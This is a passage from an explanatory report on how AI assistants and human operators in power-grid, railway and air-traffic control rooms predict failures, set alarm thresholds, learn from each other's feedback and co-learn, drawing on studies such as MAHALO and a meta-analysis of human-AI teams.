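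A prediction of failure can also help the AI choose a better action before it has to warn anyone. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) describes a model that predicts five steps ahead for each permitted action, including doing nothing. A controller then ranks the actions by the risk of a final collapse. The controller had substantially fewer failures than doing nothing, but doing nothing is a weak baseline.

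### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A model's confidence estimate can be wrong, so some developers add conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin of error around each forecast. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists conformal prediction among the methods that AI4REALNET has worked on.

Suppose a program has forecast the loading of line 7 on 99 past occasions, and engineers sort its errors from smallest to largest. The 90th error is 6 percentage points. If the new forecast is 92%, the method gives a range of 86% to 98%. If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the actual loading has at least a 90% chance of falling within the range. This coverage guarantee holds however poor the forecasting model is, but a poor model produces a wider range.

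The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the range can be much less reliable on stormy days, when an operator needs it most. If one day in ten is stormy, a range could contain the true value on 95% of calm days and only 45% of stormy ones, and the average would still be 90%.

It also requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A new solar park, a change of season or a retrained agent can break this condition. If one error in five now exceeds 6 points, the true coverage is 80% instead of 90%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) calls this 10-point shortfall the coverage gap and shows how to limit it.

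One remedy is to give recent errors more weight. If each error counts 1% less than the next newer one, an error from 100 cases ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) instead gives more weight to past cases that resemble current conditions. This restores the guarantee if engineers know how much more common each kind of condition has become, or have enough recent data to estimate it well. They can't know or estimate this for a storm unlike any on record.

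When conditions change in unknown ways, a third method keeps adjusting the range, widening it after misses and narrowing it after successes. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this guarantees coverage only on average over the whole stream of data. A year with 90% coverage can still include a run of misses in one evening. Conformal prediction works well for correcting an overconfident model in ordinary conditions, but a grid company should not rely on it to detect unusual ones.

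### When to raise an alarm

Even with a perfect estimate of the probability of failure, the decision about when to interrupt the operator also depends on how much time and effort a check takes, how much harm a missed failure would do and how often the operator would catch a failure after a warning.

Suppose a check carries a loss of 1 unit, a missed failure carries a loss of 50, and the operator catches 80% of flagged failures. Let p be the probability that the AI's recommendation will fail.

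- Without an alarm, the expected cost is 50p.
- With an alarm, the operator pays 1 for the check and still misses 20% of failures, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 50p = 1 + 10p.

If a check has a loss of 1, a missed failure has a loss of 50, and the operator catches 80% of failures when alerted, the expected loss is 1 + 10p with an alarm and 50p without one, where p is the probability of a failure. The alarm is therefore worth raising when p exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a check divided by the product of the loss from a missed failure and the share of failures the operator catches.

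The threshold should therefore change during a shift. It rises to 5% if the operator has so little time that they would catch only 40% of failures, and to 7.5% if the operator is busy and a check carries a penalty of 3 units. An attention budget also raises the threshold, because an agent with one alarm left should save it for a more serious risk.

The calculation needs real probabilities, which many predictors do not give. Lehna and colleagues trained their models on data in which half the cases were failures. If 1% of real cases are failures, an otherwise accurate model trained on such data would output about 72% when the true risk is 2.5%. A designer who set the alarm at an output of 2.5% would therefore give the operator far too many warnings.

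### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of an assistant's recommendations are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Right | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are genuine. The detector is good, but correct recommendations are so common that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than there are mistakes. This base-rate problem gets worse as the AI improves. If only 0.1% of recommendations were wrong, fewer than 1% of alarms would be genuine.

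With the costs above, the detector is still worth having, because it cuts the total cost of 100 failures from 5,000 units to 2,480. The lower figure covers the operator's 1,080 checks and 28 missed failures (10 that the detector did not flag and 18 that it flagged but the operator missed). But this assumes that the operator still catches 80% of flagged failures after hundreds of false alarms. If that share falls below 24%, the detector costs more than it saves.

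Operators may well stop paying attention to warnings that are often false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, and how the resulting false alarms can make people respond more slowly or not at all. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects, and reports that some hospital staff switched the alarms off.

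*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* tested two AI tools in about 3,000 patients. The tools mark possible growths during bowel examinations, and both found every growth when the software was tested alone. When doctors used them, only the tool with fewer false alarms significantly improved detection. The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers obeyed warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. None of these studies took place in a control room, but a grid company would be unwise to assume that false alarms don't affect its operators.

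The most direct way to raise the share of genuine alarms is to improve the detector. If it flagged 1% of correct recommendations instead of 10%, about 48% of alarms would be genuine. Designers can also run the detector only in difficult situations, such as when a line is above 90% of its limit. If 10% of recommendations are wrong in those situations, half the alarms will be genuine, even with the original detector. However, operators will then get no alarms about wrong recommendations in situations that look easy.

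Waiting longer before raising an alarm prevents some false alarms, because some threats disappear by themselves, but it leaves the operator less time to respond. A sensible compromise is to show an early, uncertain risk quietly on the screen and interrupt the operator only when the risk passes the alarm threshold. Operators can also check an alarm faster if it names the line and the suspected cause.

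A second check can help too, but only if it can be wrong for different reasons. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do so independently, it rises to 83.1%, but if the second flag merely repeats the evidence behind the first, it stays near 6.5%. Similarly, a simulation that confirms an AI's warning may add little if it uses the same wind forecast.

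### When the AI repeats what the operator knows

In an MIT model that the university publicised in November 2026, Amin and colleagues examine what happens when people overlook such repetition. A person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity, such as the evening peak on line 7, from a pool of separate clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten clues and the person has six of them, the overlap is 0.6.

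The benefit of advice is the value of its new information minus the harm from using it badly. The model mainly describes one kind of misuse, *correlation neglect*, in which people treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own. An operator who has read the wind forecast, and then sees an AI reach the same conclusion from that forecast, becomes more confident than the evidence justifies.

The average squared error of such a person is:

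error = 1/T + 2λa/T²

λ is the overlap, and a is the precision of the AI's clues, which rises as the AI uses more of them. T is a plus the precision of the operator's own clues and the precision of general background knowledge. The first term is the error if the clues were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. This table uses the model's formulas with an overlap of 0.6 and a precision of 1 each for the operator's clues and the background knowledge. Lower numbers are better.

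| AI's precision | Operator alone | AI alone | Operator with AI, overlap ignored | Operator with AI, overlap allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak AI makes this operator slightly worse, even though its advice contains some new information. When the AI is as good as the operator, the pair does better than either alone. A stronger AI improves the operator's result further, but the joint result is worse than the AI's own. The problem is how the operator combines the estimates. The last column shows that an operator who allowed for the overlap would do better than the AI in every case.

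If the overlap is below one half, advice always helps someone who would otherwise ignore it. Above a second limit, which is 0.75 with these numbers, the person and the AI together never do better than the better of the two alone. This is one possible explanation for the finding by Vaccaro and others that such pairs often do worse than their better member.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This conclusion is too strong for control rooms, because in the model the clues an AI can access limit how precise it can become. If it has no data on the crew working at substation 5 or on a tired controller, it may never become precise enough to decide alone. The model also leaves out deadlines and responsibility, and assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is. The paper presents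 a mathematical argument and no new experiment, though it draws on earlier experiments that found correlation neglect.

It still gives developers useful practical advice, which is to train AI to predict what operators miss, even if that does little for the AI's accuracy when tested alone. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a suggested interface that shows the AI's uncertainty and prompts the user to look for other sources when agreement could be misleading. A grid assistant could mark a recommendation as "based on the wind forecast you have already seen". Measuring the overlap precisely would take research that Amin and colleagues leave for later, but a developer could start by comparing the AI's inputs with what operators already have on their screens.

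## How the AI learns from operators

When operators know something that is missing from the AI's data, it often shows in how they respond to advice, and the AI can learn from those responses. Leyli-abadi and colleagues include two separate functions for this in their design, one that collects operators' feedback on the help they received and one that learns from their actions.

### What each signal can teach

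| Signal | What the AI can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | What operators do in which situation | Why they did it, or whether another action would have been better |
| Acceptance | The advice seemed good enough to carry out | Whether the operator checked it or had a better idea |
| Rejection | The operator saw something wrong | What was wrong, and what to propose instead |
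| Edits | Which part of a plan to change, and how | Whether the same change is right on other days |
| Comparisons | Which of two plans the operator prefers and, over many pairs, which trade-offs they make | Whether either plan is any good |
| Stated goals | Priorities, even for situations with no past data | Exact trade-offs, or whether operators act on what they state |

An operator's edit usually gives the AI more information than a rejection. If an assistant chooses from 2,000 switching actions, a rejection rules out one of them, while an edit shows which one the operator wanted. Neither shows the operator's reason. An operator who moves a plan away from substation 5 because a crew is there today may be happy to use the substation tomorrow. Letting operators tap a reason from a short list would help the AI tell a temporary obstacle from a lasting preference, but it would add a few seconds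 to each decision.

### Imitating what operators do

Imitation learning uses past decisions directly. It trains the policy to make the operators' recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising this sum over all recorded decisions:

loss = − Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the situation in the i-th record, aᵢ is what the operator did, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to that action. Suppose a dispatcher held a freight train. If the policy gives that action a probability of 80%, the record adds 0.22 to the loss. If it gives only 10%, the record adds 2.30, and training changes the policy more.

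The method does not require anyone to specify what operators are trying to achieve. This is convenient, but it is also the method's main weakness, because the policy has no goal from which to work out a new action when the network gains a new line or timetable. The training data also contain few examples of situations that good operators avoid, so the policy has little to guide it when its own mistake creates one. The grid agent that imitated a simulator had an easier task, because the simulator could rate every option in any situation.

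### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal behind the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy, whereas the inverse method starts with an expert's policy and looks for rewards that would make it the best one. A reward r fits if no single departure from the expert's behaviour would pay off:

r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) ≤ V(s), for every situation s and action a

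V is the value of continuing to act as the expert does, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Once the AI has a reward, it can plan for situations the expert never met.

Many rewards fit the same observed decisions. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes no action better than any other. More realistic goals can be just as hard to tell apart. A dispatcher who always holds freight trains for late long-distance trains may be trying to save passengers time, follow a company rule, or keep a slow train off a busy junction. These goals lead to different decisions only in unusual cases, such as when the long-distance train is empty.

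*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024), which CORDIS lists among AI4REALNET's publications, shows that data from less skilled people can narrow the set of rewards that could explain an expert's behaviour. Its simplest example has two situations and two experts. In a railway version, a senior dispatcher holds a freight train, a junior one reroutes it, and both act the same way afterwards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

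The senior dispatcher's choice implies only that holding is at least as good as rerouting, so the difference in reward could be anything from 0 to 1. If the company also knows that the junior's results are at most 0.1 worse, the difference can be at most 0.1. Only 19% of the reward pairs that fit the senior's behaviour also meet this limit. The AI can then reasonably treat rerouting as a close second choice, which is useful when there is nowhere to hold the train.

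The junior has to behave differently from the senior but do almost as well, because a junior who copies the senior or whose results could be arbitrarily bad adds nothing. The method also needs more data than learning from one expert does.

A harder problem for a control room is obtaining the figure of 0.1. It measures how much worse the junior does by the true goal, which the AI is still trying to discover. A railway could measure the difference by punctuality instead, but it would then be assuming that punctuality is part of the goal. If the figure is too low, the method may rule out the true goal.

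Poiani and colleagues also assume that one of the experts is optimal, which nobody can confirm for grid switching. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop this assumption. They set a limit on how far from optimal each person's behaviour may be and keep only the rewards that satisfy all the limits. Adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the data are varied enough, the set can come close to the right one even when none of the people is near-optimal. The method has been tested on a small artificial grid world and on language models, but not yet on records from a real control room.

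### Learning from a choice between two plans

Preference learning asks less of the operator, who only has to choose between options. A common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose an assistant scores plans with a weight of −0.5 per switching action and −0.2 per 10 MWh of redispatch.

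| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Switching actions | 1 | 3 |
| Redispatch | 60 MWh | 10 MWh |
| Score before the choice | −0.5 − 1.2 = −1.7 | −1.5 − 0.2 = −1.7 |
| Score after the choice | −0.54 − 0.60 = −1.14 | −1.62 − 0.10 = −1.72 |

The scores are equal at first, so the model gives each plan a 50% chance. The operator picks A. The model then adjusts each weight by one gradient step, a small change in the direction that makes the observed choice more probable:

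new weight = old weight + rate × (1 − predicted chance of the chosen plan) × (amount in chosen plan − amount in rejected plan)

With a rate of 0.04, the weight for switching becomes −0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −0.54. The weight per 10 MWh of redispatch becomes −0.2 + 0.04 × 0.5 × (6 − 1) = −0.10. The predicted chance that the operator prefers A rises to about 64%.

After this single choice, the model treated one switching action as equivalent to 54 MWh of redispatch, up from 25 MWh, which is a large change for one choice. Most of the shift comes from the redispatch weight, because the plans differ by five units of redispatch and only two switching actions. The operator may instead have wanted to avoid a substation that only plan B uses, in which case both adjustments are wrong. A practical system would take smaller steps, ask about many different pairs of plans and include the substation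 in its scoring.

In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues criticise existing methods for interpretable agents because they collect preferences only after training, and propose using preferences during training instead. For a grid company, this would mean involving operators before the assistant's behaviour is fixed.

### Steering the search for airspace sectors

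The evolutionary search for airspace sectors scores each layout on factors such as how unevenly it divides the workload and how much it changes the old layout. *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (2013) also lists coordination between sectors and the number of points where traffic enters them. No fixed weighting of these factors will suit every shift, and none of the factors includes the supervisor's knowledge of the people on duty.

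An interactive search lets the supervisor supply the missing judgement. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) describes how people evaluate such a system's proposals, either explicitly or through their behaviour. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET has developed this approach for sectorisation using the CMA-ES algorithm. The algorithm draws candidates at random around a central point, moves the centre towards the best ones, and spreads the next round further in the direction that has produced better candidates. It needs only a ranking of the candidates, which a supervisor can give more easily than numerical scores.

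CMA-ES searches over continuous numbers, but assigning a block of airspace to a team is a yes-or-no choice. CMA-ES can instead search over the weights of the costs, with another program building a layout from each set of weights. In an invented example, the weights for balanced workload and for few changes both start at 5. CMA-ES draws four pairs of weights, (3, 7), (4, 4), (6, 6) and (7, 3), and the supervisor sees the four resulting layouts. The supervisor ranks the layout from (7, 3) first and the one from (6, 6) second. If the first counts twice as much as the second, the new centre is about (6.7, 4), so the next layouts will be better balanced but involve more changes.

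The supervisor's patience limits how many layouts the search can try. Ten rounds of six layouts, at 15 seconds per layout, take 15 minutes. That is acceptable before a planned military exercise but far too long when a controller falls ill. Another difficulty is that CMA-ES tends to produce candidates so alike that people rank them inconsistently (*Improving through Interaction*, 2026). Supervisors would probably have the same trouble with sector layouts that differ by one small block, so the program should show them layouts that differ visibly.

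A supervisor who ranks layouts is still reacting to whatever the program offers. *Guiding Designs of Self-Organizing Swarms* (2013) distinguishes this from a search in which the user decides when and how to apply each step. In that kind of search, a supervisor could combine the northern half of one layout with the southern half of another, or ask for variations on a favourite. By contrast, *User Selection Criteria of Airspace Designs in Flexible Airspace Management*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, describes a simulation in which participants chose from layouts that algorithms had already produced.

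More control does not guarantee a better layout, since a supervisor can also steer away from a good one. CORDIS credits the AI4REALNET method with transparency and control but reports no figures on layout quality or the time supervisors need.

### Giving controllers their own solutions back

The MUFASA project tested whether air traffic controllers would follow advice from an AI that had learned their style perfectly. Researchers in the field call this match between the AI's style and the operator's "strategic conformance". To test it without having to train an AI, the project recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts, meaning situations in which two aircraft would come too close. It later showed them their own solutions in disguised scenarios, as if a machine had produced them. Controllers accepted this advice more often, and responded faster, than when the advice did not match their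 style, but they still rejected their own past solutions in 25% of cases.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the reason in a study of 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved the same conflict four times, with other conflicts in between. How consistent they appeared depended on how consistency was defined. Seven always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, and four always steered it in front, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

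The 25% may therefore be because people vary, or because the researchers had copied the wrong feature of people's style. Prejudice against machines could also explain it, but the evidence for this is weak. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as human or automated, and accepted 19 of 20 proposals in total. In a questionnaire, they rated the advice labelled human as somewhat safer and more like their own.

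That high acceptance rate should concern anyone who wants to train an AI on acceptances, because two of six respondents said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The trainees were more selective, accepting 14 of 18 proposals in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two styles.

### The MAHALO experiment

The later MAHALO project added machine learning and tested whether the effect of a matching style depends on how much the AI discloses about its advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Two controllers' data were lost, leaving 18 Italian and 14 Swedish controllers.

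Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and advised a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. They could accept the advice or modify it, and in Sweden they could also reject it. The advice came in three styles:

- **personal**, matching that controller's own solutions;
- **group**, matching the controllers as a whole;
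- **optimised**, calculated to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of anyone's preferences.

It also came with one of three amounts of information: a line showing the heading, the same line on a solution space diagram, or both with a written explanation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, for 18 runs each.

| Site and scenario | Advice with which controllers agreed more |
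|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall difference between styles |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, scenario B | Personal and group, over optimised |

Westin and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. Controllers agreed with personal advice more than with optimised advice in one of the four cases, and less in another. In the Italian scenario A, controllers also changed the planned distance between the aircraft by only 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised, compared with 1.62 when it was personal.

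Part of the explanation is that "optimised" meant different things at the two sites. The Italian version acted early and aimed for a gap of about 7 nautical miles, while the Swedish one acted later and aimed for about 10.5. Controllers who normally kept a gap close to the advised one tended to respond better, although there were exceptions and the groups had only seven or nine members. This suggests that an AI might gain much of the benefit by learning just the controller's preferred gap instead of a whole style. Westin and colleagues suggest making this gap adjustable.

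Extra information had no consistent effect on its own. If anything, controllers responded less favourably to advice that came with more information, perhaps because they could see more easily that it aimed for a gap they would not have chosen. This could mean the information was useful, since an explanation should help people reject advice as well as accept it.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether AI can learn an individual's style, because 36 conflicts per person were too few to train stable personal models. The researchers instead worked out each controller's style from the recorded patterns. The group model did learn from data, using 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 for the Swedish version. Westin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained personal models for 12 novices. These models predicted the novices' choices better than group models did, and worked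 best for those who were consistent.

The MUFASA follow-up ends by suggesting conformance as a starting point. An assistant would first match each controller's style, then move gradually towards better solutions as trust grew. Neither project tested this, and controllers might keep trusting the assistant because it used to agree with them, even if its newer advice was worse.

### How learning from operators goes wrong

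An AI that copies operators also copies their bad habits. For example, if grid operators have long preferred redispatch because their old software made switching slow to plan, an AI that imitates them would still recommend redispatch long after the software had gone. Inferring the operators' goals does not necessarily help because, as Kim and colleagues explain, methods that pick the most probable reward tend to give high rewards to frequent actions, even when those actions are not the best. Developers can check for copied habits by comparing the AI's advice with a simulation of the alternatives.

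Learning only from accepted advice creates a different bias, because it can make the AI overestimate how often its advice works. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations and operators accept 70, of which 66 work. Of the 30 they reject, 15 would have worked. The true success rate is 81%, but an AI that learns only from the accepted recommendations would estimate 94%. It would be most overconfident about the advice that operators rightly rejected. The simulator replays described earlier correct much of this bias, provided the simulator includes whatever the operator knew.

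The AI's advice also influences the decisions it later learns from. If operators accept a mediocre plan because it is listed first, the next version will treat their acceptance as evidence that the plan was good. Asking operators for their own plan before showing them the AI's, even in a small share of cases, would provide data free of this influence.

Small updates can add up to drift, a gradual change that nobody intended. In the preference example, suppose the operator sees the same two plans twice more and picks A each time. The weights become about −0.59 for switching and +0.03 for redispatch. Because the redispatch weight is now positive, the model scores a plan higher for using *more* redispatch, although the operator has done nothing unreasonable. A designer can prevent this error by forcing both weights to stay negative. Other errors will need tests, such as a set of plan pairs whose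 correct order is obvious.

Learning from several people can produce advice that suits none of them. If half the controllers turn an aircraft 15 degrees left and half turn it 15 degrees right, a model that averages them will advise flying straight on, into the conflict. The MAHALO models avoided this by choosing among separate ranges of headings, but a group model of that kind still favours the majority's style. In the MUFASA follow-up, Westin and colleagues warn that personalised automation, such as a separate model for each controller, may make handovers harder, because the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing and why. A shared model with a few personal settings that are displayed at the handover seems a better compromise.

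### Learning in service or between versions

An AI can update itself after every decision or stay fixed until engineers release a new version. Mussi and colleagues describe a grid assistant that learns continuously from operators' feedback. They also want continuous monitoring and stress testing, which conflicts with continuous learning. If operators make 60 choices a day and each changes the model, there will be 60 versions a day, too many to test on rare failures. After an incident, investigators would also have to work out which version gave the advice.

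Periodic retraining avoids this by separating the collection of feedback from its use:

1. The system records its advice, the operator's response, any reason given and the result.
2. Engineers mark cases that should not become general rules, such as a plan the operator changed because of a crew on site.
3. They retrain a copy of the AI while the old version stays in service.
4. They run both versions on the same difficult scenarios and on recent shifts.
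5. Someone with the authority to do so approves the new version, operators learn what has changed, and the old version remains available.

The drawback is that an assistant that makes the same mistake five times in one evening may keep making it until the next release. But many corrections concern temporary facts and do not require learning. If an operator can enter "substation 5 unavailable until 18:00", the assistant can apply the restriction at once and drop it when the work ends. An AI that learned to avoid substation 5 would have to unlearn this the next day.

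Frequent updates also make the AI harder for operators to understand. An operator who has learned that the assistant underestimates evening loads may overcorrect after an unannounced update fixes the problem. Periodic retraining is therefore the safer default for the part that finds and ranks actions, even where regulators allow learning in service. Faster learning makes more sense for settings that can do little harm, such as the order in which equally safe plans appear or a controller's preferred gap within an approved range. MAHALO used fixed models in its main experiment and MUFASA replayed recorded solutions, so neither shows how controllers would cope with an AI that changes while they work with it.

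## How operators learn from the AI and keep their skills

In co-learning, the AI learns from operators' corrections, and operators also change by working with the AI. They may get better at running the network, or they may slowly lose the skills for tasks that the AI now does for them.

### Four things to learn

Mussi and colleagues distinguish four mental models that operators have to build and keep up to date. The examples in the table are invented.

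| Mental model of | What the operator needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The network | How it responds to events and actions | Switching at substation 5 pushes power onto line 12 |
| The AI | What it can and cannot do | Its plans are good on calm days but poor when a storm arrives early |
| Colleagues | How one's own choices affect them | Relieving line 7 uses up the next region's spare capacity |
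| Oneself | One's own habits and biases | A tendency to order redispatch too soon |

Operators learn little of this from an AI that only gives recommendations. Hamouche and colleagues compare such an AI to a maths teacher who tells students the answers. In their view, operators learn from it by accident at best, and at worst they lose skill.

Operators learn how reliable an AI is by seeing it succeed and fail, but this takes a long time. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving ten correct recommendations in a row, and one that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance. After ten successes, an operator cannot be sure which of the two they are using, although the second makes twice as many mistakes.

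### The learning cycle

Hamouche and colleagues want designers to support learning deliberately. They start from Kolb's cycle of experiential learning, in which people have an experience, reflect on it, form a general concept and then test the concept by experiment. For each stage they list things an AI could do. Applied to line 7, the overloaded line from earlier examples, the cycle could run like this:

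1. Experience: as the load on line 7 rises, the AI draws several ways the evening could develop, and the operator notes which one they expect.
2. Reflection: after the shift, the AI puts the operator's forecast of 95% next to the actual peak of 108% and marks the moment when the two began to diverge.
3. Concept: the AI finds similar evenings and helps the operator write a rule, such as "if solar output drops quickly, expect an overload on line 7, unless the wind is strong".
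4. Experiment: the operator varies the wind and solar output in a simulator to see when the rule fails, and watches for the same pattern on the next shift.

In one of the functions listed for the third stage, the AI drafts the rule, which spares the operator the thinking that the stage should train. Another function, in which the AI only encourages the operator to formulate a rule, seems better, perhaps with the AI then searching past data for counterexamples.

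### Co-learning as a research idea

The idea that people and computers could learn together dates back at least to the 1990s. In *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning*, Van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2019) made it more specific by proposing that machines, like people, should have mental models of the task and of their own role.

*Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) distinguishes three terms that researchers had used loosely. Co-adaptation takes seconds to hours, often happens without anyone noticing, and may not last. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, has learning as an explicit goal, and produces behaviour that persists. Co-evolution continues for weeks to years.

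In their account, co-learning alternates between two stages. The partners first adapt to each other, then communicate about what has changed so that they can use it again. For example, a dispatcher might start leaving freight trains to the AI during one busy evening, which is co-adaptation. If the two confirm this division of work and still use it a month later, they have co-learned.

Most of the research concerns settings other than electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025) reviews work on robots, brain-computer interfaces, healthcare and education. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) reports that models of how humans and AI learn from each other are still lacking.

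### An experiment with learning on both sides

Van Zoelen and colleagues tested the first stage, co-adaptation, with a simple computer game. A person and a virtual robot had to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift and break large rocks. The person could move only small ones but could predict which rocks would fall. Each participant played five rounds with an easy pile and three with a harder one, which contained a rock that nobody could pick up.

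The robot used reinforcement learning to choose among three routines: one picked up every rock, a more passive one dealt with large rocks, and one broke rocks. The game penalised the robot for taking time and for hurting the victim. Every routine it tried therefore received a negative score, while untried routines stayed at zero, so it tried all three in the first three rounds. After that, it chose the routine with the best record for each phase of the task.

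The 24 participants all had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and their average age was about 25. Technical problems ruled out some of the data. Of the 21 people the researchers could classify, eight did not adapt to the robot, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting for it, and seven steered it by standing on the rocks they wanted it to lift or break.

The researchers identified 23 patterns of interaction. Five were stable ways of working, such as letting the robot do most of the work or preventing damage it was about to cause. The other 18 were sudden changes, such as copying the partner or trying to signal what it should do.

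Robots whose partners steered them also learned somewhat different things from the other robots, coming to favour the passive and breaking routines while still on the easy pile. This suggests that the person's learning influenced the robot's, but the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

Participants rated the collaboration lower in the second and third rounds, when the robot was trying routines that were harder to follow, and again when the new pile arrived. Anyone who works with a learning machine has to put up with its experiments, which in a game require only some patience.

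*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that focused on the human side of co-learning. In a game, 45 people searched for victims with a robot that followed programmed rules. One group learned only from what happened in the game. The other also received prompts to explain something to the robot, give it an assignment or reflect on a problem.

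| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that mud slowed the robot down | 15 of 23 | 7 of 22 |
| Knew where to shelter from an earthquake | 20 of 23 | 9 of 22 |
| Average mental load, out of 20 | 9.7 | 6.6 |

The prompts improved people's understanding but not the team's performance, and they took effort. In an earlier version of the experiment, understanding also improved without a gain in performance. Participants found the task fairly easy and felt little time pressure, which may be why a better mental model didn't help them perform better. It could help more in a control room when something unexpected happens, but that is a guess.

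No published experiment appears to have shown an AI and professional operators of a grid, railway or airspace learning from each other. CORDIS reports that by September 2025 the AI4REALNET project had developed co-learning methods and protocols for evaluating them, but gives no results on what operators learned.

To show that both the operators and the AI learn from working together, researchers would have to hold one side constant at a time. After several months of joint work, they could test whether people had learned by giving the original AI to experienced users and to newcomers of equal skill, and checking whether the experienced users did better. They could then test whether the AI had learned by giving other newcomers either the original or the updated version, and checking whether the updated one led to better results.

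### Why human-AI pairs disappoint

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others covered 74 studies, with tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone. The pairs did better than their stronger member when people outperformed the AI, but worse when the AI outperformed people. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made the pairs better than their stronger member. A pair that does worse than its stronger member can still do better than the person alone.

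In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 studies told participants the correct answer after each case.

The table compares human-AI pairs with the better of the two working alone. The numbers are Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the typical spread is 10 points, a g of −0.31 means the pairs scored about 3 points lower on average. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals.

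| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback was associated with better results, especially when the AI also gave explanations. The estimated difference is 0.34 across all studies (−0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 in those with explanations (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check, case by case, whether the AI was reliable. That would also account for the many experiments that found no benefit from explanations.

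The re-analysis cannot establish that feedback caused the improvement, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. It compares studies that also differ in other ways. Researchers may, for instance, give feedback mostly in tasks that are easy to learn. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other known differences one at a time, and the result kept the same direction, but an unrecorded difference could still explain it. The most favourable figure, +0.30, is also based on only 24 of the 370 effect sizes.

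In control rooms, unlike in these laboratories, operators see thousands of cases over the years but often get incomplete feedback. If an operator follows the AI's advice to switch at substation 5 and line 7 stays within its limit, nobody can tell whether the line would have overloaded without the switching.

### How skills fade

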